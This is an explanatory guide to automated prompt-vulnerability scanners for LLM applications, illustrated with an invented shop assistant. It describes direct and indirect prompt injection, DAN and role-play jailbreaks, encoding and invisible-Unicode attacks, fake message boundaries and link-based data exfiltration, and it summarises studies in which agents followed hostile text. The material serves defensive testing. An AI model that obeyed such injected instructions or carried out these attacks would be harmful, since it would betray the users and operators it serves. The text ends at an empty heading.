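# Prompt-vulnerability scanners in LLM application development

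## What prompt-vulnerability scanners are

A prompt-vulnerability scanner is a program that sends attacks to an application built on a large language model (LLM), automatically determines which ones worked, and lists those for the developers. An LLM is a model that continues text. An LLM application is the software around it, which sends the model text, called the context, and uses what comes back. Teams run scanners, like other security tests, to find failures before an outsider does.

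### How a model comes to mistake data for instructions

In an invented example, an online shop has a support assistant that can read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. A customer types into the chat window that a parcel is late and that she emailed about it on Monday. Before the model answers, the application assembles a context. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which tell the assistant to be polite, refund only goods that arrived damaged, and keep internal notes private. The customer's message follows. The application then adds the text it has retrieved, which is Monday's email and a page of the returns policy. If the model requests an order lookup, the application adds the result too. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a similar context for a financial assistant, made up of the developer's line, the user's questions and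 two retrieved documents.

Each model has a chat template, a formatting pattern that joins these pieces into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and where a customer's message or a tool's result begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these special tokens separate the pieces. The same parts of the model process both the shop's refund rules and a stranger's email.

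Models make some use of role markers, but they rely heavily on how a passage sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical web text inside different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then tested a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. One conversation in one small model is limited evidence, but user-style text inside tool output behaved similarly on other models. The classifiers' measure of role confusion also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private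 data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A model may therefore treat an email to the shop as a user's instruction if it sounds like one, however the email is labelled.

NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* but warns against relying on it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping user input separate from the command, so the database can never run it. An LLM cannot enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability. If he is right, a team cannot establish that its assistant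 resists injection by inspecting how the prompt is built. The team has to send attacks and see how the assistant responds, which is what a scanner does.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer who wants a refund for undamaged goods might type a chat message designed to override the refund rule.

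In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in data that the application reads, so they never need to open the chat window. For example, an attacker emails the shop, and when an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, the application copies the attacker's words into the context. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications that they built with GPT-4, and described several ways to deliver it. For example, an attacker can put the text on a web page that a search might retrieve, or email it to the victim. The shop's assistant is exposed to the email attack by design, because it is meant to read emails from strangers.

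A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, such as working malware. As with prompt injection, the attacker is usually the user, but one who has a different goal and must get past the model maker's safety training rather than the shop's instructions. A customer who talks the assistant into an improper refund has used prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because model makers do not train models to refuse refunds.

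Sources disagree about whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people keep confusing the two (Willison (2024)). By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Scanners' labels also blur the distinction. When Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) sorted the attacks of four tools into common categories in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, they classified the tests that three of the tools label "prompt injection" as jailbreaks.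 A team that runs those tests may learn whether its model will write malware but very little about whether an email can trigger a refund.

### The four parts of a scanner

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research found the same basic design in all four tools. An attack source supplies the hostile text. A connection carries it to the target and brings back the response. A detector checks whether the attack succeeded, and a report collects the results. The target can be a bare model with a system prompt, a web endpoint, or the whole application with its tools.

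Suppose the shop's developers want to know whether a customer can get the assistant to recite its private instructions. They plant a canary, a harmless string that exists nowhere else, such as PLUM-4471-HERON, in a test copy of the assistant and add a rule to the system prompt that the assistant must not disclose it. The rule is needed because, as *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes one of the first scanners, argues, there is no failure to find where nobody has set a policy. If the shop were willing to publish its system prompt, for example, reciting it would not count as a leak.

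The attack source now selects a prompt-leaking attempt, a message that disguises a request for the hidden text as a routine editing task. The connection sends it to the test copy as an ordinary chat message. The application assembles the context, calls the model and returns a reply. If the developers had connected the scanner directly to the model and pasted in the system prompt, the attempt would have skipped the email retrieval, the order lookup and any filter the shop has installed, and the scanner would have tested a different system from the one customers use.

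The detector searches the reply for PLUM-4471-HERON and counts the attempt as successful if it finds the string. False alarms are almost impossible because the string is unique. Misses are more likely, since the assistant might spell the code backwards, or paraphrase the rest of its instructions and leave the code out. String matching also fails when the attacker's goal is an action. An assistant can claim to have issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it, so the detector should check the test copy's payment records instead of the chat. Similarly, Hofer and colleagues use a program to inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run of their experiments. Other goals, such as getting an abusive reply, leave neither a fixed string nor a changed record. For those, many scanners use an LLM judge, a second model instructed to classify the response.

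Finally, garak reports the results. It logs the prompt, settings, target's output and detector's result for every attempt, lists the successful attempts separately, and writes a summary page with the most successful groups of attacks at the top. Developers need the individual records more than the summary because the records let them send the same prompt again after making a change.

The indirect version of this test uses the same canary and detector, but the connection must be able to do more than type into the chat window. It has to place the attack inside an email in a test mailbox, ask for a summary of the inbox as an employee would, and collect the answer. This pairing of a legitimate task (summarise the inbox) with an attacker's goal (reveal the canary) is called a scenario.

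### Stock attacks, LLM-written attacks and the success rate

A stock attack comes from a fixed library written before the scan. An attacker LLM instead writes attacks while the scan runs, often from a description of the target. Brokman and colleagues distinguish the two by timing, so a library written beforehand with an LLM still counts as static. Given a sentence or two about the shop, an attacker LLM can write a message about a late parcel and a damaged kettle, which no general library will contain. It can also read the assistant's refusal and try a different approach. An attack that changes in response to the target's behaviour is called an adaptive attack.

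Stock attacks are the same every time, so a team can run them before and after changing its application and attribute a difference in results to the change, allowing for randomness in the model's replies. Their weakness is that a finite library can't cover everything an attacker might write. Derczynski and colleagues, whose own tool consists largely of stock attacks, call a fixed plan brittle and note that published attack prompts become less effective as model makers train against them. Their tool therefore also includes an attack generator.

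Whatever the source, scanners usually summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If the shop's scanner sends 50 different messages four times each and the canary appears in six replies, the ASR is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. The rate is the same whether two messages caused all six leaks or six messages each worked once. Adding attacks that every current model refuses lowers the rate without making the assistant safer. For this reason, Derczynski and colleagues think it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark. They want a scan to help people discover problems, and a single percentage does that poorly. It is more useful for comparing two versions of one application under the same attacks.

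### Where scanners came from

Scanners descend from two older security practices. Red teaming, a term borrowed from the military, means having a group play the adversary against one's own system. Fuzzing means feeding a program masses of altered or malformed input to see what breaks. Garak draws on both, using attacks that red-teamers and researchers devised and a component that varies them by paraphrase, encoding, or translation into another language and back. Its overall mechanics are modelled on Nmap, a network scanner from 1997 that sends packets to machines and analyses the responses. Detecting failures is harder than in fuzzing, where a crash is easy to notice, because a person or program has to judge whether a reply is bad.

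The first step towards automation for LLM applications came in November 2022, when *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) introduced PromptInject, a framework that composes attack prompts from interchangeable parts. Perez and Ribeiro used it to attempt goal hijacking and prompt leaking on GPT-3, which they described as the most widely deployed language model at the time. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the attacks covered 35 application scenarios. Hijacking succeeded if the model printed a target phrase instead of doing its job, and leaking succeeded if it printed some or all of its own prompt. The shop's canary test is a tidier version of the leaking test. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for the attacks to succeed, and the work won a best paper award at a machine-learning safety workshop that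 year.

General-purpose scanners followed in 2023 and 2024, and garak added PromptInject as one of its attack sources. By the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues could describe sixteen scanners, but they wrote that the category had only recently emerged and that nobody had set down its shared principles.

### Scanners, runtime filters and static analysis

Runtime filters, or guardrails, are easy to confuse with scanners. A filter sits inside the live application, checks incoming messages or outgoing replies, and blocks those that look dangerous. A scanner produces a list of failures for someone to act on, but gives no protection while it runs. A scanner can also test an application that includes a filter. Garak, for example, works with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, so a team can send the same attacks to a model under different levels of protection and compare the results. Such comparisons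 can overstate how well the filter works. If a team built its filter from the scanner's own attack library and then scanned again, the scan would mostly measure how well the filter had copied the library. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

Static analysis reads source code without running it and flags dangerous patterns, such as a database query built by joining user input into the query text. In the shop's code, it might reveal that the refund function never checks whether the order belongs to the customer who is asking. A scanner would find this serious flaw only if an attack happened to lead the assistant to it, and Derczynski and colleagues say explicitly that garak does not deal with weak access controls. Static analysis cannot determine whether the assistant will obey a hostile email, because the code that copies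 the email into the context works as the developer intended and the failure appears only when the model responds. Some scanners do use static analysis for a narrower job. CyberSecEval, a scanner from Meta, tests models that write software. Its detector runs static-analysis tools on the code the model produces but does not examine the source code of the surrounding application.

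## Deciding what to test

A worry such as "someone could trick the assistant into giving away money" is too vague for the shop's developers to scan for. They first have to specify where the attacker's text enters the application, what the attacker wants the assistant to do, and which event would prove that the assistant did it. Hofer and colleagues define their experiments by the same three choices. They also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the tools and prompt format, because a defence should not depend on keeping the design secret.

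### From a worry to a test

For the worry about money, the developers can create a test customer whose kettle arrived undamaged. The attack is sent in a chat message or an email and is meant to get that order refunded. The test fails if the payment records then show a refund. The table lists tests for five common worries, constructed in the same way.

| Worry | Entry point | Attacker's goal in the test | Event that counts as a failure |
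|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt disclosure | Chat message, or an email that the assistant summarises | Get the private instructions into a reply | The canary PLUM-4471-HERON appears in a reply |
| Leak of another customer's data | Chat message from test customer A | Obtain test customer B's order | The order lookup returns B's record during A's session |
| Unauthorised refund | Chat message, or an email about the order | Get a refund for undamaged goods | The test payment records show a refund for that order |
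| Data sent out through a link | Email that the assistant summarises for an employee | Send a made-up customer's address to an outside server | A server that the team controls receives a request containing that address |
| Off-policy answer | Chat message | Get the assistant to promise a discount | A reply makes a promise that a written rule forbids |

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the prompt contains. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many system prompts contain credentials as well as rules. It cites two leaks from 2023, in which outsiders extracted the full prompts of Snapchat's My AI and of Bing Chat, including Bing Chat's hidden codename, "Sydney". If the shop's prompt contains the password to the order database, the developers should move the password elsewhere before scanning.

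The table lists the data leak as a failure of the order lookup instead of the reply. If the lookup returns B's record to A's session, the application has already failed, even if the assistant doesn't repeat the details. Web developers call this an insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which the application gives a record to anyone who supplies its number. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the LLM usually carries the attacker's request to a component that trusts whatever the model sends, rather than creating the flaw itself. The team would therefore need to add an ownership check to the lookup, since rewording the system prompt would leave the flaw in place.

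The link attack works in two steps. First, a hostile email gets the assistant to include an image or link in its summary, with the customer's details in the web address. Then the employee's browser loads the image, or the employee clicks the link, which sends the details to the server at that address. The developers should log both steps because they have different remedies. A model can write a dangerous address that the chat page then blocks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a similar two-step attack on DeepSeek's chat service, in which the model produced a script and the harm came from the web page running it.

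Off-policy answers are the hardest to define, and Brokman and colleagues concede that what counts as an invalid response can be subjective. Giskard, one of the scanners they compared, takes a description of the application and, for most attacks, a list of requirements. The list is either predefined or written by an LLM for that attack, and it shapes both the attack and how the reply is judged. A general list will miss rules that only the shop knows, so the developers should write their own. These should be specific enough for a judge to apply, such as "The assistant never offers a discount" rather than "The assistant is helpful and accurate".

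### Why the entry point belongs in the test

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that resists an attack in one place also resists it elsewhere. They gave 13 models simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Changing nothing else, they put the same attack text either in the result that a tool returned or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it decides which tool to use.

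Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of attempts when the attacker's text was in the tool's result and 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the result and 6.8% for the description. Sakib and colleagues compared the models in pairs and found that the safer model depended on the entry point in 35 of 78 pairs (44.9%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a ranking from one entry point was of very little use for predicting the ranking from the other.

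Testing only tool results was risky for fewer models than those examples suggest. For the median model, the worse of the two entry points was just 1.4 percentage points above the tool-result figure, and two models accounted for most of the average gap. The experiment also used mainly one family of attack text. But a shop can't know in advance whether its model is an exception, so if it connects a courier's parcel-tracking tool, its developers should test the tool description, which the courier writes, as well as the inbox. A small trial may show which entry point needs more testing. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to predict which entry point would be weaker in a fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases.

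### The prompt with a bare model

The easiest target to set up is the model alone, with the shop's system prompt pasted in. The team needs little more than an account with the model provider and a copy of the prompt. Brokman and colleagues describe scanners as taking a target LLM as input, so most tools can test it this way with hardly any work. This setup suits the disclosure and off-policy tests, and quick comparisons between two models or two wordings of a rule.

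The team can also give the model a description of the refund tool and see whether an attack makes the model request a refund. This test can't show whether the shop's refund code would have rejected the request or whether the order lookup checks ownership, because neither piece of code is running. Skipping the rest of the application can cause misses as well as false alarms, such as a reported leak that the shop's filter would have blocked.

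### The deployed endpoint

A scanner can instead log in as a test customer and send messages to the address that the shop's chat window uses. Its attacks then pass through the application's filters and any rewriting of the input. Whoever sets this up has to work out the message format, handle logins and stay within rate limits. They don't need to change the application or see its code, so someone outside the team can do it too.

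In the best-known early trial at this level, described in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried a tool called HouYi on 36 commercial applications. In an earlier pilot on ten of them, existing attacks partly succeeded on only two. One application, a decision-making aid, rephrased everything the user typed before analysing it, which broke the attacks. Others treated the input as material to analyse and ignored any instructions in it.

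HouYi began by using an application normally and having an LLM infer its purpose from the answers. It then built an attack from three parts: text that resembled ordinary input, a separator meant to make the model treat what followed as a new task, and the attacker's request. The first request was a harmless question with a known answer. If the attack failed, HouYi rewrote the first two parts and tried again. Once the attack worked, HouYi kept those two parts and swapped in other requests.

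Liu and colleagues tested attacks with five goals: revealing the prompt, writing unrelated code, adding a fixed word to the answer, writing spam, and asking users for personal information. They ran each attack five times and checked the results by hand. They achieved at least one goal on 31 of the 36 applications, and ten vendors, including Notion, confirmed the findings.

Of the 31 applications counted as vulnerable, prompt leaking succeeded on 13, and Liu and colleagues marked it as not applicable to the other 18. For those 18, "vulnerable" means that an outsider could get the application to do things like write code or spam. That can cost the vendor money, since it pays for the outsider's use of the model, but it is much less serious than leaking a customer's order. HouYi did not test attacks hidden in outside data. The applications used 2023 models, so the success rate is weak evidence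 about current ones.

The trial still shows that results are hard to interpret from outside an application. A model asked for its prompt may invent one, so Liu and colleagues had to ask vendors whether the leaks were real. For the writing assistant Writesonic, they also built a copy from the leaked prompt and found that it gave strikingly similar answers. The shop's developers can avoid this problem by planting a canary. Failed attacks were just as hard to interpret. Of the five applications that resisted the attacks, three used specialised models and one put the model's output through several stages of processing, so the attacks may have failed for reasons unrelated to security. Some attacks failed only because the application returned an error, which a scanner could easily record as a pass.

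### The whole application

At the most thorough level, the team runs a test copy of the assistant with its tools, a mailbox the team can fill and records the team can inspect. All five tests in the table work at this level. It is also the only level that reliably tests the email attacks and shows which tool the assistant called, with what arguments, and what changed afterwards. It takes the most effort to prepare, because someone has to build the mailbox, invent the customers and write a check for every goal.

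The research test environment *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a useful pattern to copy. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a state and tools that read or change it. The workspace's state, for example, is an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. When the agent sends an email, a new message appears in the simulated outbox. Debenedetti and colleagues filled these environments with dummy data, partly written by LLMs and then checked by hand.

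Some of the data contains placeholders for attack text, for example in the middle of an otherwise ordinary email. The designers recorded the sequence of tool calls that solves each legitimate task so that they could put the placeholders in data the agent would read. The shop needs the same precaution. If the hostile email is in a folder that the assistant never opens, the test will pass without showing whether the assistant can resist the attack. Position within the text also matters, since attacks near the end of a tool's response worked best in the 2024 experiments with GPT-4o.

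AgentDojo then pairs every legitimate task in an environment with every attacker goal. The workspace environment has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 scenarios. The four environments together had 629 at launch, and Hofer and colleagues put the current number above 900. The shop could start with 24 scenarios by pairing six everyday tasks with the four goals in the table that a program can check.

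AgentDojo includes the program that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after each of Hofer and colleagues' runs. Debenedetti and colleagues chose it over an LLM judge because an attack that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They rejected LLM-simulated tools for the same reason. These checks are strict, so the goals need to be simple. One AgentDojo goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, and the recorded success rate was 0%. The shop should therefore test a refund and a data leak separately.

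A second program checks whether the agent completed the legitimate task, both with and without an attack, because an assistant that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure. Hofer and colleagues describe another check worth copying, in which the tester gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can do it at all. If the refund tool is broken in the test copy, every attempt to steal a refund there will fail. The shop can detect the fault by requesting a legitimate refund on a damaged kettle.

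### What whole-application tests have found

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, and much of what it found would not be visible in the chat window. The program reads the tools' source code to find operations that could do serious damage, such as running a command, and traces back to other tools that could pass attacker-controlled text to them. It then writes a request that gets the agent to follow that chain, inserts an attack, and checks for the effect.

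ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. In the shop, an equivalent might be an assistant that copies part of a customer's email into an order note on Monday and treats the note as an employee's instruction on Tuesday. The email reader and the refund tool could each pass when tested separately. Agents followed only 27% of known chains at first, but 95% after ChainFuzzer revised its requests using records of the agents' tool calls. A scanner without those records would probably miss many of the chains, and its report would not show that it had missed them.

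Wu and colleagues assumed a determined attacker in arriving at their 365 findings. They reworded attacks that the models refused, reasoning that a refusal can hide a weakness in the tools behind it. The count is therefore evidence about how these applications are built, but it does not measure how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 models. They asked it to fix a bug and run a security scan, using an outside scanning tool controlled by an imaginary attacker. Their program, which had access to the agent's tool calls, achieved nine of ten attack goals. A comparison program without that access achieved six. All three extra successes exploited the same oversight: Gemini CLI restricted many of its tools to the project folder but did not restrict its command line.

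Ten goals is a small sample, and the two programs also wrote their attacks differently. A larger comparison on AgentDojo isolates the effect of seeing tool calls. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attack goals when it could see the calls and 59.6% when it couldn't. Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills". Of ten malicious skills they took from its public registry, only one worked as published. After VeriGrey rewrote them, eight to ten worked, depending on which of three models ran the assistant.

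Deliberately vulnerable applications offer different evidence, because the tester knows the flaw is there. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built one called TicketOracle, whose assistant can make the server send web requests to places it should not reach. They tried five attack scenarios on seven models, and the results varied substantially between models even though the flaw was the same. A scan can therefore come back clean because the model is cautious, even though the code is vulnerable. If the shop later switches to a cheaper model, the flaw may become exploitable even if nobody has changed the refund function.

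### A safe place to run the tests

A successful attack does what it was written to do, so the developers need to make its actions harmless. The shop's test copy should send refunds to a simulated payment service. The developers should replace only that service and keep the real refund function, since mocking the whole function would also remove the checks that the scan is meant to test. They should also invent all customers, orders and emails, because a copy of last month's inbox would put real people's addresses into scan logs and send them to the model provider.

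The test copy should hold no live credentials except keys the application can't run without, and those should belong to a separate test account with a low spending limit. One of the Gemini CLI goals was to save the agent's API key, the password that lets it use the model, to a location chosen by the attacker. If the key worked, a successful attack during testing would expose it.

The test copy needs network access only to the model and the team's own collecting server, which stands in for the attacker's server in the link test. The developers should block everything else, including outgoing mail. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini CLI in an isolated, single-use Docker container because an agent with a command line can make drastic changes to the machine it runs on. The shop's assistant can do less damage, but the developers should still restore the mailbox and payment records between attempts.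 A hostile email left over from one attempt could cause a failure in the next, which the report would list under the wrong attack.

Finally, the team needs permission from the companies whose systems the attacks will pass through. If the shop uses a hosted model, the provider receives every attack, and hundreds of them from one account can look like the work of a real attacker. The developers should read the provider's rules on security testing and ask if they are unclear. They should do the same for the courier's tracking tool unless they replace it with a mock. Liu and colleagues tested other companies' live services. They avoided mass repetition so as not to misuse the vendors' resources, reported their findings to the vendors, and named only the three applications whose vendors had agreed.

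## Choosing a scanner and running its stock attacks

Once the shop's developers have a test copy, the easiest attacks to send are ones that other people have already written. Garak, an open-source scanner that Nvidia maintains, has a large library of them. Its harness runs the scan. By default, the harness sends each chosen set of attacks to the target in turn and passes the replies to that set's detectors.

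### A garak scan, step by step

Garak calls the connection to the target a generator. It has ready-made ones for OpenAI, AWS Bedrock, Hugging Face and several other services, which need little more than a model name and an API key. For the shop's own chat endpoint, the developers would use the REST generator, which can connect to most web services. They describe the endpoint in a short file that gives its address, the login header, where the attack goes in the request, and which field of the response holds the assistant's answer.

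That file can't describe the email attack, in which the hostile text goes into a mailbox and the answer comes out of the chat window. However, Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to accept any Python function as a generator, so the developers could write one that handles the test mailbox and returns the assistant's summary to garak.

To scan the bare model, the developers also need to replace garak's default system prompt with their own. The default is a placeholder that contains none of the shop's rules, so a scan that uses it doesn't test the shop's prompt. Individual attacks can also override the system prompt, so the developers should read the logged prompt before they conclude that a successful attack works against the shop's prompt.

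Next, the developers choose which probes to run. A probe is a set of attacks of one kind, together with the code that sends them. According to garak's *Getting Started*, a scan runs all but a few probes by default, and those few run only if requested by name. The developers can narrow the selection by probe name or by risk category, such as OWASP's entry for prompt injection. Garak's command reference of October 2026 lists a new option for selecting probes, `--spec`, and marks the older `--probes` option as deprecated, so commands copied from older tutorials may stop working.

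The developers also set how many times garak sends each prompt, since a model may refuse an attack once and comply the next time. The configuration guide lists a default of five, but the readme for version 0.15.0 lists ten, so it is safer to set the number explicitly. The number of tries has a large effect on the bill. Some probes adjust their size to a preferred limit of 256 prompts, and at five tries each, one such probe sends about 1,280 messages. For a first run, garak has a "fast" configuration that uses only some of the light probes.

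A buff changes the attacks before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing them or encoding them in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Another buff translates them into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for a model to learn from. It uses the translation service DeepL, so the shop would need a DeepL account and would be sending its attacks to one more company.

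Garak applies no buffs by default. When the developers turn one on, garak stops sending the original prompts unless they also change a second setting. They should change it, because if a Base64 attack succeeds and nobody has tried the plain version, they can't tell whether the encoding made any difference.

Each probe has a primary detector and sometimes extra ones, which garak skips by default to save time. Detectors can disagree about the same replies. In a sample run from garak's *Reading the results* (2023), the small model GPT-2 produced 20 replies to a profanity probe. One word list flagged none of them and another flagged three, a 15% failure rate. A "pass" in the report therefore means only that one particular detector found nothing.

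The developers will have to write their own detector for PLUM-4471-HERON, because the detectors that come with the stock attacks look for other strings. If they select it for the scan, garak uses it in place of the probes' own detectors. Garak's detectors give each reply a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher normally counts as a successful attack. The developers should keep that threshold fixed between scans, since moving it can change the attack success rate even when the assistant hasn't changed.

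### What the report lets a developer reproduce

Garak writes its log during the scan. In garak's *Reporting*, each attempt has a status that shows whether garak has sent it, received a reply, or scored the reply. If the scan crashes, developers can see which attacks never got a result. Garak also counts replies it couldn't score and leaves them out of the success rate.

Those missing results can be numerous. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for Cohere's models because the company's service rejected so many of the toxic prompts. The shop could have the opposite problem if its endpoint returns errors in the same field as ordinary answers, because garak may count those errors as passes. Somebody should read a few dozen of the replies that passed before looking at any percentages.

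The summary page shows an absolute score and a relative score for each probe. The relative score compares the target with other models and systems that garak's maintainers have tested recently. Garak converts both scores into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). When it combines several results into one grade, it uses the lowest, because an average could hide a serious failure. The relative grade is of limited use to the shop, because an assistant can do better than most other systems and still give away refunds.

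The developers can use the log of individual attempts to repeat a failed test or score the old replies with a better detector. The log doesn't record what happened outside garak, such as which emails the application retrieved, what the order lookup returned, or which version of the model was behind the endpoint that day. The shop's own logs have to record those details. Garak also accepts a random seed, but a hosted model may still give different answers to the same prompt.

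### The main families of stock attack

Before trying any attack, the developers should ask the assistant directly for what an attacker would want. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour it tries to produce, and uses requests with no attack technique to find out what the target does anyway. If the shop's assistant recites its private instructions to anyone who asks, the developers can't credit a successful role-play attack to the role-play. Garak's support for this check was still experimental in July 2026, but the developers can do it themselves by typing a few questions into the chat window.

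**Instruction override** is the simplest family of attacks. The attacker tells the model to drop its current instructions and do something else. Garak's PromptInject probes do this and check the reply for a set phrase. A success shows that a user's text can displace the developer's task, at least for a trivial request. That is a reason to try the refund test next, but a model that will print a harmless phrase may still refuse to issue a refund.

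**Role-play** attacks cast the model as a character who isn't bound by the usual rules. The best-known are the "do anything now" (DAN) prompts, which circulated widely online. Another set casts the model as the user's grandmother, who supposedly used to recite software product keys. Most of these are jailbreaks, so they test the model maker's safety training more than the shop's system prompt. A success suggests that the training depends on how a request is framed, and that reframing a refused request can get it through.

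The developers should also check what the detector counted as a success. Derczynski and colleagues describe DAN detectors that look for phrases in which the model announces its new persona. Such a detector would record a success even if the model then refused to do anything harmful.

**Encoding** attacks disguise text so that a filter designed for plain language won't recognise it. Garak's encoding probes present an encoded string and check whether the model produces the decoded version. A success shows that the model could decode the text and that no filter blocked the input or output, but not that the model would follow an instruction hidden in the same way. The developers need to test that separately, with the canary as the goal.

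A more capable model can be easier to attack with encoded text, because the attack works only if the model can decode it. In the sample scans in garak's readme, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoding attacks than text-babbage-001, an older and weaker OpenAI model that decoded only two of the formats. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason to rerun these probes after an upgrade. One variant is particularly relevant to the shop because it uses Unicode characters that a model can read but a screen doesn't display, so an employee could open a hostile email and see nothing unusual.

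**False message boundaries** imitate the markers that separate messages, to make the model take the text that follows for a developer's instruction or a tool's result. The attack can succeed for two reasons. The application may be letting the model's real special tokens through when they appear in a customer's text, which developers can fix by removing or escaping them. Or the model may be going by the style of the text, as in the role-confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues, where removing the markers made almost no difference. To find out which, developers can send one version with the real tokens and another that only imitates a new message in ordinary words. If both work, removing or escaping the tokens won't be enough.

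**Continuation** attacks give the model the beginning of a text to complete. Garak's versions include unfinished slurs and openings that tend to lead to abuse. Other probes use passages from well-known texts to see whether the model will reproduce its training data. None of these is phrased as a request, so a model that has learned to refuse requests may still continue the text. For the shop's chat window, the main danger is that someone shares a screenshot of an embarrassing reply. The danger would be greater if the assistant also completed half-written replies for employees, because continuing someone else's text would then be part of its normal use.

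### How the scanners differ

According to Webster's *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Promptfoo has an LLM read an application's system prompt and write attacks tailored to it, whereas garak uses a library of known attacks. Promptfoo can reach an application through a web interface, a Python script or an automated browser. Webster also lists tests for documents leaking to the wrong user and for tampering with the values an agent passes to its tools. The shop's order lookup and refund function would need both kinds of test.

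Webster is Promptfoo's chief executive, and his comparison is out of date on one point. He describes garak as focused on single replies, but garak now has a probe called Agent Breaker for applications with tools. Agent Breaker takes a list of the agent's tools, or asks the agent for one, and has an attacker LLM write attacks on each tool. It makes at most five attempts per tool by default, revising the attack after each failure.

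Agent Breaker starts a new conversation for every attempt, so it can't show whether a customer could succeed through persistence over a long chat. It also judges success by talking to the agent, so the developers would still have to check the payment records themselves. Garak doesn't run Agent Breaker unless the developers select it.

With Microsoft's PyRIT, the team assembles more of the scan itself. According to PyRIT's *Scanner Configuration Reference*, a scan file has to specify seed prompts, attack scenarios, a target and a database for the results. The team can add an attacker LLM, transformations called converters, and its own scoring. A PyRIT scan takes longer to set up than a garak scan, but it suits a team that wants control over each part. PyRIT's *Garak Scenarios* contains encoding attacks modelled on garak's, so a team that runs both tools shouldn't count two clean results on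 encoding as independent evidence.

Giskard also has attacks that it doesn't base on a list of requirements. *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)* lists probes that scramble a prompt in many ways or search for better wordings, and *Harmful Content Generation* adds attacks that span several messages.

| Scanner | What it can attack | Where the attacks come from | Attacks over several messages | Effort to start |
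|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Hosted and local models, web endpoints, Python functions | Mostly a fixed library, with a few LLM-driven probes | A few probes | One command for a hosted model, a short file for an endpoint |
| Promptfoo, according to Webster | Whole applications, through the web, Python or a browser | An LLM, using the application's own prompt | Yes | A configuration file that describes the application |
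| PyRIT | A target that the team defines | Seed prompts, with an optional attacker LLM | Yes | The most, since the team assembles the parts |
| Giskard | Chat applications and agents | Prepared attacks, variations and LLM-written ones | Yes | A description of the application and its rules |

Promptmap and Prompt Fuzzer are smaller open-source tools that focus on the system prompt. They work for a quick check of a new prompt, but the shop would need something else for the refund test.

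The shop could reasonably start with garak, because the canary test needs only an endpoint file and a small detector. It would need an LLM-driven scanner for attacks that mention kettles and late parcels. None of these tools comes configured with the location of the shop's payment records, so the developers have to write the check for those records themselves. A scanner that makes it easy to add their own check is more useful to them than one with a longer list of attacks.

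### OpenAI's agreement to buy Promptfoo

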